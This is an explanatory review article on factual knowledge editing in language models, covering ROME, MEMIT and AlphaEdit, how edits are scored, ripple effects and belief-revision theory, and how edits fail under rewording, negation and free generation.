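# Ripple effects and generalization failures of factual knowledge edits in language models

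## What is a factual edit, and how do rank-one and mass editing work?

A knowledge edit is a targeted change to a trained language model, meant to give it a new answer to one factual question without altering the rest of its behaviour. A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from what came before. What it can recall, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set by training. Most editing methods write the fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, here (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris), and alter some of the weights so that the same subject and relation lead to a different object, such as Rome. Researchers have made such edits one at a time and by the thousand. They have found that an edit often fails to produce ripple effects, the further changes that the new fact implies, and that it can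 disturb unrelated facts, which is called spillover here. Edits to moral judgements or behavioural tendencies raise similar questions.

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) proposed editing as a way to correct models already in use, because ordinary further training on one corrected example tends to overfit. For example, a model trained in 2019 might still favour Theresa May as the British prime minister. An edit needs to change more than the model's answer to a direct question. A model that names the new prime minister when asked directly, but relies on the old one everywhere else, is still wrong in most of the places where the fact matters.

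The survey *Editing the Mind of Giants* (Hsueh, Huang and colleagues, 2024) separates editing methods that modify the model's existing weights from those that leave those weights unchanged and add new parameters, consult an external memory or state the new fact in the prompt. Some methods of the first kind train a second network to compute the change. MEND, by Mitchell and colleagues, starts with the gradient from ordinary training on the corrected answer, which gives the direction to move each weight to make that answer likelier. Small auxiliary networks then turn this gradient into a more targeted change. They learn beforehand from example edits, with one penalty for failing on related questions and another for altering the answers to unrelated ones.

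Locate-then-edit methods instead identify the layers thought to hold a fact and calculate new weights for them directly. The standard method for editing a single fact is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

### Layers, matrices and the idea of a store

Today's large language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a vector, that is, a list of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, the model in the main ROME experiments, has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. Each layer adds two contributions to the vector at every token:

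hˡ = hˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

Here hˡ is the token's vector after layer l. The attention part of the layer produces aˡ, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part, which works on each token separately, produces mˡ. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

The weights are stored in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Multiplying a vector by a matrix gives a new vector whose entries are weighted sums of the old entries. A feed-forward part has two such matrices. The first expands the token's vector into a longer one, and a simple function then shrinks many of its entries or sets them to zero. The second matrix, W, turns the resulting vector, k, back into one of the original length, so the output of the feed-forward part is m = Wk.

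The idea that this arrangement is a kind of memory comes largely from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Feed-forward layers contain about two thirds of a transformer's weights, but researchers knew little about their role. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 feed-forward units in a 16-layer model and collected the 25 training texts that activated each unit most. Graduate students found at least one pattern in every unit's texts. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly shallow, such as texts ending in the same word, while units in the upper layers tended to respond to topics, such as television shows. Each unit also adds its own fixed vector to the output. In the upper layers, the word this vector promoted most was the next word in the matching text in up to 3.5% of cases, against 0.0004% for a random guess.

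This evidence suggests that the layers act as a store, but it falls well short of showing that each unit holds one fact. A typical input activated hundreds of units in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every unit in it. The store interpretation is still in use, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents it as one interpretation of what these layers do.

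ROME uses a version of the idea that does not depend on single units. It treats the entire matrix W as a linear associative memory, a model of memory from the 1970s. The whole of the long vector k is the key, and the memory returns Wk for it. One matrix can hold many key-value pairs if training chooses its entries to minimize the total squared error over all of them. Since the pairs share the same entries, writing in a new pair can change what the matrix returns for the others.

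### Causal tracing and the last token of the subject

Meng and colleagues tried to find which of the 48 layers the edit should change, and at which token, with a procedure called causal tracing. It runs the model three times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the correct next word is "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the experimenter records every internal vector.
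2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the input vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restoration run, the noise stays, but the experimenter puts back one clean vector, at one token and one layer, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. The amount by which the probability of "Seattle" recovers is the indirect effect of that vector.

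Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL recalled correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. As expected, restoring a vector just before the prediction helped. More surprisingly, restoring a vector much earlier in the computation, at the last token of the subject's name, also helped. Restoring the single vector at layer 15 there recovered 8.7 percentage points on average. To separate the effects of the feed-forward and attention parts of the layer, the researchers restored each part's outputs across ten neighbouring layers at a time. At this early site, feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6.

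The last token of the name makes sense as a location because it is the first point where the model has the whole name. Tokens in these models cannot draw on later ones. The pattern has exceptions. For "Windows Media Player" the decisive token was "Windows", and for "Mitsubishi Electric" the word "Electric" hardly mattered.

From these traces, Meng and colleagues hypothesized that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model receive a vector representing the subject and return properties of that subject, and that attention in later layers carries the relevant property to the end of the prompt. ROME therefore edits a single feed-forward matrix, at layer 18 in GPT-2 XL. Later work disputed whether tracing finds the right place to edit.

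### The ROME update

Suppose an edit should change the Space Needle's location to Paris. ROME first finds a key vector k∗ for the subject. It runs the model on short random openings followed by the subject's name, records the long middle vector of the chosen layer at the name's last token, and averages the results. It uses random openings because the vector varies with the preceding text, and leaving them out made the edits somewhat worse. The key k∗ represents only the Space Needle and contains nothing about its location, because the relation is not introduced until the second step.

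In that second step, ROME looks for a target vector v∗, the output that the layer should return for this key. All the weights stay fixed. The method treats the layer's output at the subject's last token as a free vector z and improves it by gradient descent, which means a series of small adjustments, each in the direction that most reduces a chosen penalty. The penalty has two terms:

−(1/N) Σⱼ log P_z(o∗ | xⱼ + p) + D_KL( P_z(· | p′) ‖ P(· | p′) )

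P is the probability that the unedited model assigns, and P_z is the probability once z replaces the layer's output. The prompt p states the subject and relation, the xⱼ are N random openings, and o∗ is the new object, "Paris". The first term is small when the model predicts "Paris" after many different openings. In the second term, p′ is the prompt "Space Needle is a", and D_KL measures how far the predictions for this prompt differ from the unedited model's. This term discourages a z that makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris but also stop describing it as a tower. The search runs for at most 20 steps, and its result is v∗.

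The third step writes the pair into the matrix:

W′ = W + L(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ, with L = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

W and W′ are the second feed-forward matrix before and after the edit. The superscript ᵀ swaps rows and columns, so it turns a column vector into a row. C equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are key vectors that the layer already uses, and C⁻¹ is the inverse of C. C measures how strongly ordinary text uses each direction among the keys, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 key vectors taken from Wikipedia text. L is a column vector proportional to v∗ − Wk∗, the gap between what the layer should return and what it returns now. The method is called rank-one because the product of a column and a row is a matrix of rank one, the simplest kind of change to a matrix.

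The formula solves a constrained problem. Let V contain the outputs for the old keys K. Among all matrices that return exactly v∗ for k∗, ROME takes the one with the smallest squared error ‖W′K − V‖² on the old pairs. The derivation assumes that training has already made W the best matrix for those pairs, so WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. The constraint adds a Lagrange multiplier L (the standard device for minimising under a condition), and the equation becomes W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Lk∗ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (W′ − W)C = Lk∗ᵀ, and multiplying by C⁻¹ gives the update.

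It is easy to check that the new matrix does what the edit requires. The quantity (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗ is a single number, and L has that same number as its denominator, so the two cancel:

W′k∗ = Wk∗ + L(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗ = Wk∗ + (v∗ − Wk∗) = v∗

For any other key k, the output shifts by L multiplied by the number (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk. To illustrate the role of C, let W be the two-by-two identity matrix, k∗ = (1, 1), and the target v∗ = (2, 1). Suppose that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so existing keys use the first coordinate more heavily than the second. The update then adds a matrix with rows (0.2, 0.8) and (0, 0). The key (1, 1) now gives (2, 1), but the output for (1, 0) also moves by 0.2 and the output for (0, 1) by 0.8. ROME places most of the disturbance in directions where few existing facts are estimated to be, but it does not remove it.

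The guarantee also covers only one vector and one matrix. In a real sentence, the key for "Space Needle" will differ a little from the average k∗, and whether the model then outputs "Paris" depends on all the later layers, so an edit that is exact in the algebra still needs testing.

### MEMIT: many edits over several layers

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues extended the approach to large batches with MEMIT, which they tested with up to 10,000 facts at once (*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, 2022).

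MEMIT no longer requires an exact result for each new fact. It looks for the matrix with the smallest total squared error over the old pairs and the new pairs together. If K₁ contains the new key vectors as columns and M₁ the corresponding target vectors, then the change Δ to add to a layer's matrix W is:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, with R = M₁ − WK₁

R is the gap for all the new facts at once. C₀ has the same role as C in ROME, but is multiplied by a factor (typically 15,000) that sets the weight of the old associations relative to the new ones. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that the main difference between the two objectives is that ROME imposes the new fact as an equality constraint, while MEMIT relaxes this to least squares.

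For a single new fact, ROME closes the whole gap between the old output and the target vector, whereas the MEMIT formula closes the fraction q/(1 + q), where q = k∗ᵀC₀⁻¹k∗. Weighting old knowledge more heavily makes q smaller and the edit weaker. In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues observed that with few edits, ROME generalized better to rewordings but was slightly less specific. They thought the equality constraint was the likely reason.

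MEMIT also spreads its edits across several layers, because smaller changes to each matrix had proved more robust in earlier work. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, these are layers 3 to 8. For each fact, gradient descent first finds the vector that the subject's last token should have after layer 8 for the model to predict the new object. MEMIT then edits the layers in ascending order. Layer 3 supplies about a sixth of the necessary change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. Each change alters the input to all later layers, so MEMIT recalculates the internal vectors after each step.

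### AlphaEdit: keeping away from preserved knowledge

In MEMIT's formula, fitting the new facts better can increase the error on the old ones. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to avoid this trade-off by restricting the directions in which an edit can act.

Let K₀ contain the key vectors of knowledge that should stay as it is. In practice, Fang and colleagues followed the usual approach of estimating it from 100,000 fact triples drawn from Wikipedia. If these keys leave some directions unused, then a change that responds only to the unused directions has no effect on them. Mathematicians call the set of such directions a null space. To find it, AlphaEdit decomposes the matrix K₀K₀ᵀ into perpendicular directions (its eigenvectors), each with a number (its eigenvalue) that shows how much the preserved keys use it. The method keeps the directions with eigenvalue zero as the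 columns of a matrix Û and forms the projection matrix P = ÛÛᵀ, which erases everything outside them. It follows that PK₀ = 0, and therefore that

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The edited layer returns the same outputs as before for every preserved key. In the two-coordinate example above, suppose all preserved keys lie along the first coordinate. The projected edit can then respond only to the second coordinate, and it adds a matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). The key (1, 1) still gives (2, 1), and the output for (1, 0) does not change.

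With the old facts protected in this way, AlphaEdit can drop them from the objective. Its full update is

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

where Kₚ contains the keys of facts edited in earlier rounds and I, the identity matrix, comes from a term that keeps the change small. Fang and colleagues describe the projection as a single added line of code, and the same P serves for every later edit.

In practice, the protection is weaker than the equation implies. Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in a real model, so the implementation keeps every direction with an eigenvalue below 0.01, which allows some interference. K₀ is also only a sample of what the model can recall. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) similarly note in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* that the guarantee holds for a fixed snapshot of preserved knowledge. They reproduced AlphaEdit's main editing scores on the original models,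 but found that performance degraded after about 5,000 edits.

### How researchers score an edit

The three standard measures are efficacy, paraphrase generalization and specificity. They are easiest to explain with an example from CounterFact, a set of 21,919 test records that Meng and colleagues built for the ROME paper. Each record specifies a false fact to insert, so that the model is unlikely to have learned it already. One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara, its real location, to Glasgow.

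**Efficacy** measures success on the prompt used for the edit, "The headquarters of Gazi University is in". The edit succeeds if the model now gives "Glasgow" a higher probability than "Ankara".

**Paraphrase generalization** applies the same criterion to two rewordings, one of which is "Gazi University is headquartered in".

**Specificity** is measured on up to ten prompts about other subjects for which Ankara is the right answer, such as the airline AnadoluJet and the Turkish Red Crescent. After the edit, "Ankara" should remain more probable than "Glasgow" on these prompts. Meng and colleagues chose these subjects because their internal vectors are close to that of the edited subject, so an edit is more likely to affect them.

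Other papers call efficacy "reliability" and specificity "locality". The CounterFact scores compare only two candidate answers. A success means that the model now gives Glasgow a higher probability than Ankara, but it might still not write "Glasgow".

The other common test set, zsRE, is stricter in this respect because the new answer has to be the model's top prediction. It consists of questions with true answers, such as what year the Panzer 58 tank entered service. Each comes with a rewording and an unrelated question, which is drawn at random and may have nothing in common with the edit. In the ROME paper, seven editing methods all scored between 23.2% and 24.9% on zsRE specificity, and the unedited model scored 24.2%, so the measure could hardly distinguish careful methods from damaging ones.

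The methods differed much more clearly on CounterFact. The table gives the percentage scores that Meng and colleagues reported for single edits to GPT-2 XL on 7,500 records.

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
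| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

The first row gives the scores before any edit. The false answer was already more probable than the true one in about a fifth of the records, and the right answer for neighbouring subjects was more probable only 78.1% of the time, so ROME's specificity of 75.4% is a loss of 2.7 points. All four editing methods could produce the new answer to the original prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning carried the answer over to rewordings but also spread it to neighbouring subjects. Fine-tuning with a limit affected those subjects less but often failed on the rewordings. Only ROME did well on both. The locate-then-edit approach was founded on the claim that changing one matrix in the middle of the model could do this, altering a fact across rewordings without altering neighbouring subjects.

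Meng and colleagues took this as support for their account of where facts are stored. They also tried editing the attention weights in a later layer to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The resulting model produced the new location when given the original prompt, but its other outputs still described the tower as a symbol of France. Text generated by the model edited with ROME called the tower the symbol of Rome and placed it across from St. Peter's Basilica.

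Such samples suggested that an edit could affect text beyond the wording used to make it. After an edit that put Liberty Island in Scotland, GPT-2 XL wrote that the island's surroundings included Loch Lomond. But the paper also reported that ROME's edits work in only one direction. "The Space Needle is Seattle's iconic landmark" and "Seattle's iconic landmark is the Space Needle" each need a separate edit.

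## What else ought to change when one fact is changed?

After Meng and colleagues edited a model to place Liberty Island in Scotland, the model wrote that the island's surroundings included Loch Lomond. This fits the new location, but the edit specified only Scotland, so a location in the Hebrides would have fitted just as well. Researchers need a standard for what should follow from an edit before they can count its failures to spread, and they have found it difficult to agree on one.

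### The ripple set and its severity

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, gave the definition of ripple effects that later benchmarks build on. They treat a model's knowledge as a graph K of fact triples. An edit δ replaces one triple (e, r, o) with (e, r, o′), where e is the subject. The ripple set R(δ) contains every further triple that the model must add, change or delete for K to reflect the world after the edit. They call the number of triples in this set, |R(δ)|, the severity of the edit.

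Moving Rome from Italy to France is a severe edit. Cohen and colleagues note that it would also change the country of the Colosseum, the language spoken in Rome and much else. Giving the musician Prince a new sibling is more realistic and has a more local effect. The new sibling must also have Prince as a sibling, and a question about the professions of Prince's siblings gains an answer. Cohen and colleagues expect edits to well-known subjects to be more severe, so their benchmark, RippleEdits, has a separate group of edits to subjects with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. *SUIT* (2025) uses this group as a high-severity test.

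RippleEdits tests a sample of the ripple set, limited to facts within two steps of the edited subject or object. Some of its questions test for changes, such as whether the edit also holds under the name Prince Roger Nelson. Others test that facts stay the same, such as that Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling. Editing methods averaged only 38% to 66% on these tests. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same standard, with one set of facts that should change along with the edit and another that should not.

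All these definitions depend on "the state of the world after the edit". If a footballer really changes clubs, anyone can look up his new league and where he now lives. RippleEdits includes 2,000 such edits, drawn from recent changes to the public database Wikidata.

### Why false edits leave so much open

Most test edits are false. Cohen and colleagues made the other half of RippleEdits by replacing the object in true triples with another of the same type, so an edit could make London the capital of France. CounterFact consists entirely of such edits. No evidence shows what else would be true under a false edit. If London were the capital of France, France might have conquered England, or London might be the name of a French city.

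One edit in *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) replaces the inverse-square law of gravity with an inverse-cube law. Slocum and colleagues ask whether the length of the year on Earth should then change, or whether some mechanism would preserve it. The new law determines how quickly the Sun's pull weakens with distance, but not how strong it is where the Earth is. If the pull there stayed the same, a circular orbit would still take a year. But orbits under an inverse-cube law are unstable, so the Earth might not stay in orbit. Slocum and colleagues settle such questions by writing a detailed description of the altered world before they implant the fact.

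More ordinary edits have the same problem. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) discusses an edit that changes the citizenship of the chemist Carl Bosch from German to Canadian. The model might reasonably move his birthplace to Canada too, but it should not change his gender. A specificity test that included his birthplace could penalize a sensible inference, so the study used GPT-4 to filter out such cases.

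Even the Prince example is ambiguous. Cohen and colleagues cite his mother as a fact that should stay the same when he is given a new sibling. But they also describe a rule that siblings have the same mother. Applied to Prince, this rule would give him the new sibling's mother, though it could equally give the sibling Prince's mother. The two could also be half-siblings with different mothers.

### What philosophers have said about revising beliefs

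Philosophers were studying this problem long before language models existed. The dominant theory of belief revision is the AGM model of 1985, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. The model represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences that contains all its own logical consequences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains. To revise the set, the person adds a new sentence and removes enough old ones to avoid contradiction, giving up as little as possible.

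When a new fact conflicts with old beliefs, logic requires giving up at least one of them but often does not determine which. Suppose someone believes that the Colosseum is in Rome and that it is in Italy, and then accepts that Rome is in France. They must give up one of the two old beliefs. Cohen and colleagues sensibly assume that it is the belief that the Colosseum is in Italy, but giving up the belief that it is in Rome would also restore consistency. Gärdenfors proposed that people should first give up the beliefs with the least explanatory power, and so keep laws of nature over single facts. This helps little with the gravity edit, which replaces a law and leaves the single facts in place.

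The right revision can also depend on how someone came to hold a belief. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently, while Bob expects Smith to vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party will not support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it and Bob now expects her not to. Both responses are consistent, and a list of the two men's earlier beliefs would not have shown the difference.

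An edit can correct a mistaken belief or update a belief because the world has changed. The edit about Rome could be either. If France annexed the city tomorrow, its inhabitants would go on speaking Italian, but if Rome had always been French, they would probably speak French. So the language of Rome, one of the consequences that Cohen and colleagues list, belongs in the ripple set only if the edit is read as a correction.

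Theories of counterfactuals, statements about what would be true if something else were, face a similar difficulty. On the popular account of David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, one considers the possible worlds where the supposition holds that are closest to the actual world. But what counts as close depends on context, which an edit usually lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) cites W. V. Quine's example of Julius Caesar in charge during the Korean War. In a discussion of Caesar's brutality, it is natural to say that he would have used the atom bomb, but in a discussion of his choice of weapons, one might say catapults.

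### Twelve open problems

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that knowledge editing has inherited these difficulties and list 12 open problems. Five concern what an edited model should do, three concern how to build tests, and four concern whether language models have editable beliefs.

The central problem in the first group is that many edits are compatible with several possible worlds. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and it is unclear what probability an edited model should give to each. The consequences are hardest to work out for radical edits. If the Moon were made of cheese, we would have to decide whether the Apollo missions brought back cheese and reported it as rock. Hase and colleagues would still like to test such edits, since a method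 that can change a model's most basic beliefs should be able to change others.

A typical edit also lacks context: it consists of a prompt and a new answer, with no source, evidence or explanation. This seems to matter. In *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made an unedited 7-billion-weight model begin its answer with a false fact, and the model then contradicted that fact in up to 95.6% of cases. Adding a story about how the fact came to be true reduced this to 6.6%.

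Tests are hard to build partly because many consequences are only probable. Learning that a newly discovered animal is a vertebrate should change the probability that it is venomous, but even experts may disagree about how much. Some facts in existing test sets are also too vague to have one right answer. One CounterFact prompt is about Tom Hanks's profession and has "actor" as the expected answer, although Hase and colleagues found 13 professions listed for him. They also criticize the habit of testing edits that replace true answers with false ones, because earlier work found that inserting falsehoods is easier than correcting a model's mistakes.

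A language model learns from text by many authors, and it may imitate different people in different contexts instead of having one set of beliefs. If so, it is unclear whose beliefs an edit changes. There is also little reason to expect a few steps of training on one sentence to make the model rationally revise all its related beliefs, since ordinary training never requires this.

### An ideal reasoner as the answer key

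Because no answer key exists, Hase and colleagues built a small artificial world in which they could calculate the right answers. They took subjects and facts from Wikidata and defined five dependencies between relations. For example, where a person studied affects their likely occupation, and their place of birth affects their likely citizenship. They then generated a corpus of 204 million tokens about 100,000 facts. The corpus was deliberately noisy, so different sentences might name different schools for the same person. A transformer with 83 million weights, trained from scratch on this corpus, learned more than 90% of the facts.

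The answer key came from a Bayesian model, which starts with a probability for each possibility and adjusts it as evidence arrives. For a basic fact, such as where someone studied, the probability of object o is

p(o | s, r) = (1 + nₒ) / Σⱼ (1 + nⱼ)

where nₒ is the number of sentences in the corpus that give o as the object for subject s and relation r, and the sum runs over all possible objects. For a dependent fact, such as occupation, the model averages over the possible schools:

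p(job | person) = Σ p(job | school) × p(school | person)

An edit counts as 1,000 new sentences, or as the smallest number that raises the new fact's probability to at least 95%.

Suppose there are only three schools, and the corpus places a woman at school A eight times, at school B twice and at school C never. The probabilities of A, B and C are 9/13, 3/13 and 1/13. Suppose also that 20% of people from A, 10% from B and 70% from C are architects. The probability that she is an architect is about 22%. An edit that places her at C with a weight of 1,000 raises the probability of C to 1,001/1,013, or about 99%, and the probability that she is an architect to about 69%.

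Hase and colleagues tested 5,000 edits, using a form of fine-tuning that makes rank-one changes to the feed-forward matrices. The table shows how often the language model's answer matched the Bayesian model's.

| Question | All edits: before | All edits: after | Dependent answer should change: before | Dependent answer should change: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 96% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
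| A dependent fact about the same subject | 93% | 76% | 97% | 1% |
| The same relation for another subject | 92% | 91% | 91% | 90% |

The edits almost always succeeded on the original prompt and hardly affected other subjects. But when an edit should also have changed the answer to a dependent question, the model was right only 1% of the time. For example, after an edit gave the writer Grace Stone Coates a new university, her most likely occupation should have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but it didn't. The model also failed to assign a high probability to the edited sentence with "is true" added at the end. This failure is weaker evidence against editing, because the model had handled such sentences poorly before the edit and did not seem to have learned what the logical words meant.

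The 1% figure also depends on a debatable choice of ideal. In the Bayesian model, a person's occupation depends only on their school. Sentences about Coates's own occupation count toward the statistics for her school, but not as separate evidence about her. The ideal reasoner is therefore like Bob, who lets one belief depend on another, while the language model behaves more like Abe. Someone who had repeatedly read that Coates was a producer might reasonably still believe it after learning that she had studied elsewhere. Bob's answer is correct within the artificial world, because the corpus was generated with occupation depending on school. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that other Bayesian models are possible and that a larger language model might do better.

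### Consequences that are not in doubt

Benchmarks can avoid much of this problem by testing only consequences that are clear without a theory of counterfactuals. Siblinghood is necessarily symmetric, so if Prince has a new sibling, that person has Prince as a sibling. Similarly, an edit about Prince is also about Prince Roger Nelson. A model that gets such consequences wrong has failed by any reasonable standard.

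RippleEdits partly does this, using rules that Cohen and colleagues wrote by hand for which of its 54 relations depend on which. They also checked 200 test questions and judged all of them sound, but they checked only whether the question and answer were of the right types, such as a person for a sibling, and not whether the answer followed from the edit. They say it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect.

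Chained questions require a further assumption. "The Colosseum is in France" follows from the edit about Rome only if the Colosseum stays in Rome. Test sets usually assume that everything except the edited fact stays the same, which is reasonable for one edit but can fail for many. MQuAKE, a widely used set of multi-hop questions, has a standard sample of 3,000 cases. *DeepEdit* (2024) found that 998 of the sample's answers were wrong when all its edits applied together, because an edit from one case changed the answer to another. Such errors can be fixed, and the newer benchmark *COMPKE* (2025) filters out conflicting edits.

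Tests limited to undisputed consequences cover only part of what a person would infer. They leave out probable consequences, such as the effect of a different education on someone's career, and much of what would follow from a severe edit like moving Rome. A low score on these tests is strong evidence that an edit has not spread properly, but a high score would show only that the model draws the easiest inferences.

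## Does an edit survive rewording, negation and ordinary conversation?

An edited model should give its new answer whenever the edited fact comes up, whatever the wording. This requires less of the model than inferring the edit's consequences. For example, a model edited to place Gazi University in Glasgow should still do so when someone rewords the question. It should not complete "Gazi University is not in" with "Glasgow", or go back to Ankara halfway through a conversation.

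### What paraphrase tests vary

Most paraphrase tests reword the prompt but keep the subject's name. For example, Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, reproduce a CounterFact record that changes Leonardo Balada's workplace from Pittsburgh to Paris. The edit uses the prompt "Leonardo Balada found employment in". The paraphrase puts an unrelated sentence about an army training camp before "Leonardo Balada worked in".

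This is a fairly easy test for locate-then-edit methods. ROME acts on the vector at the last token of the subject's name. Later words, such as "found employment in" or "worked in", cannot affect that vector. The sentence about the army camp can affect it, but ROME's random openings allow for this kind of variation. A high score therefore shows that the edit still works with a new opening and a new verb, but not that the model would give the new answer if someone described Balada without naming him.

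Scores on the same test also depend heavily on what counts as success. In 2022, ROME scored 96.4% on CounterFact paraphrases, where an edit succeeded if the model rated the new answer as more probable than the old one. Yang, Sun and colleagues instead measured how many of the new answer's tokens the edited model predicted correctly in *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025). A refined version of ROME scored between 42% and 47% on this measure, across three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The models differ too, so the scoring may not explain the whole gap.

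### Negated prompts and true-or-false questions

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how edited models handle negated prompts. They applied nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, to two open models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using four datasets. Each model received 2,000 edits in batches of 100. One edit changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model should then complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but should not give that answer when the prompt ends in "is not". Liu and colleagues also tried using the negated sentence for the edit itself.

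The table shows how often Llama-3-8B, edited with MEMIT, gave exactly the answer named in the edit, such as "English". Wiki-Counterfact is another set of edits that insert false facts.

| Dataset | Edited with "is", asked "is" | Edited with "is", asked "is not" | Edited with "is not", asked "is not" | Edited with "is not", asked "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 |
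| zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 |

The last row shows that on Wiki-Counterfact, the nine methods gave the edited answer to only 4% to 8% of negated prompts on Llama and 2% to 15% on Qwen. These figures do not support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that all nine methods collapse entirely on all four datasets. Liu and colleagues also write that these errors are more common on Wiki-Counterfact than on the other datasets, but their tables show the opposite, and they do not explain the low figures.

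The negation test also lacks a baseline from the unedited models. A model that knows Darrieux spoke French could sensibly continue "is not" with "English", so some of the 69.4% may predate the edit. Language models also struggle with negation in general. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they wrongly flag negated statements as false, and that using AlphaEdit to insert negated facts helped only slightly.

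Two other results are harder to dismiss. The last column of the table shows that after an edit saying what a fact was *not*, such as that Darrieux's mother tongue was *not* English, the model usually gave the answer the edit had ruled out. Existing knowledge of the right answer would not explain this. The other result comes from *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio Syrian, the models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". Qin and colleagues compared probabilities before and after editing and found that the new answer's probability rose on negated prompts almost in proportion to its rise on the original ones, so the edits themselves must have caused the increase.

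Liu and colleagues also asked the edited models to judge whether the new statement was true or false. On Qwen, MEMIT's efficacy of 93.4% on CounterFact fell to 37.3% on this test. On Llama it fell less, from 98.2% to 64.6%, and AlphaEdit scored 76.5% on the true-or-false test. Some scores rose instead. With Qwen on MQuAKE, for example, EMMET produced the new answer for 38.2% of prompts, but the edited model judged 74.1% of the new statements true.

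These percentages leave out statements that the model labeled true both before and after the edit. Suppose a model labels 20 of 100 statements true both times, and 30 of the other 80 true only after the edit. Its score is 37.5%, although it now labels half of all the statements true. Leaving out those 20 lowers the score, but it also takes the unedited model's answers into account, which the negation test does not do. The true-or-false result is therefore better evidence than the negation test that an edit can change what a model writes after a prompt without changing which statements it labels true. Liu and colleagues suspect that edits tie the subject's name directly to the new answer and largely bypass the words in between.

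### Letting the model write its own answer

Many editing studies test the edited model with teacher forcing instead of letting it write freely. The scorer supplies the question and the correct answer together and checks the model's prediction for each token of that answer. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that the model's earlier predictions then have no effect on later ones. If the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", a model that would have begun with "Albert" still receives "Wilhelm" and can score points for "Conrad" and "Röntgen". The scorer also stops at the end of the correct answer, so it ignores anything the model would have written next.

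Yang and colleagues tested how much these practices raise the scores. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets, and used edits to correct a model's wrong answers. These edits therefore insert true answers, unlike those in CounterFact. On Llama-2-7B-chat, six editing methods averaged 96.8% with conventional scoring. The average fell to 38.5% when the model wrote its own answers and GPT-4o-mini judged them.

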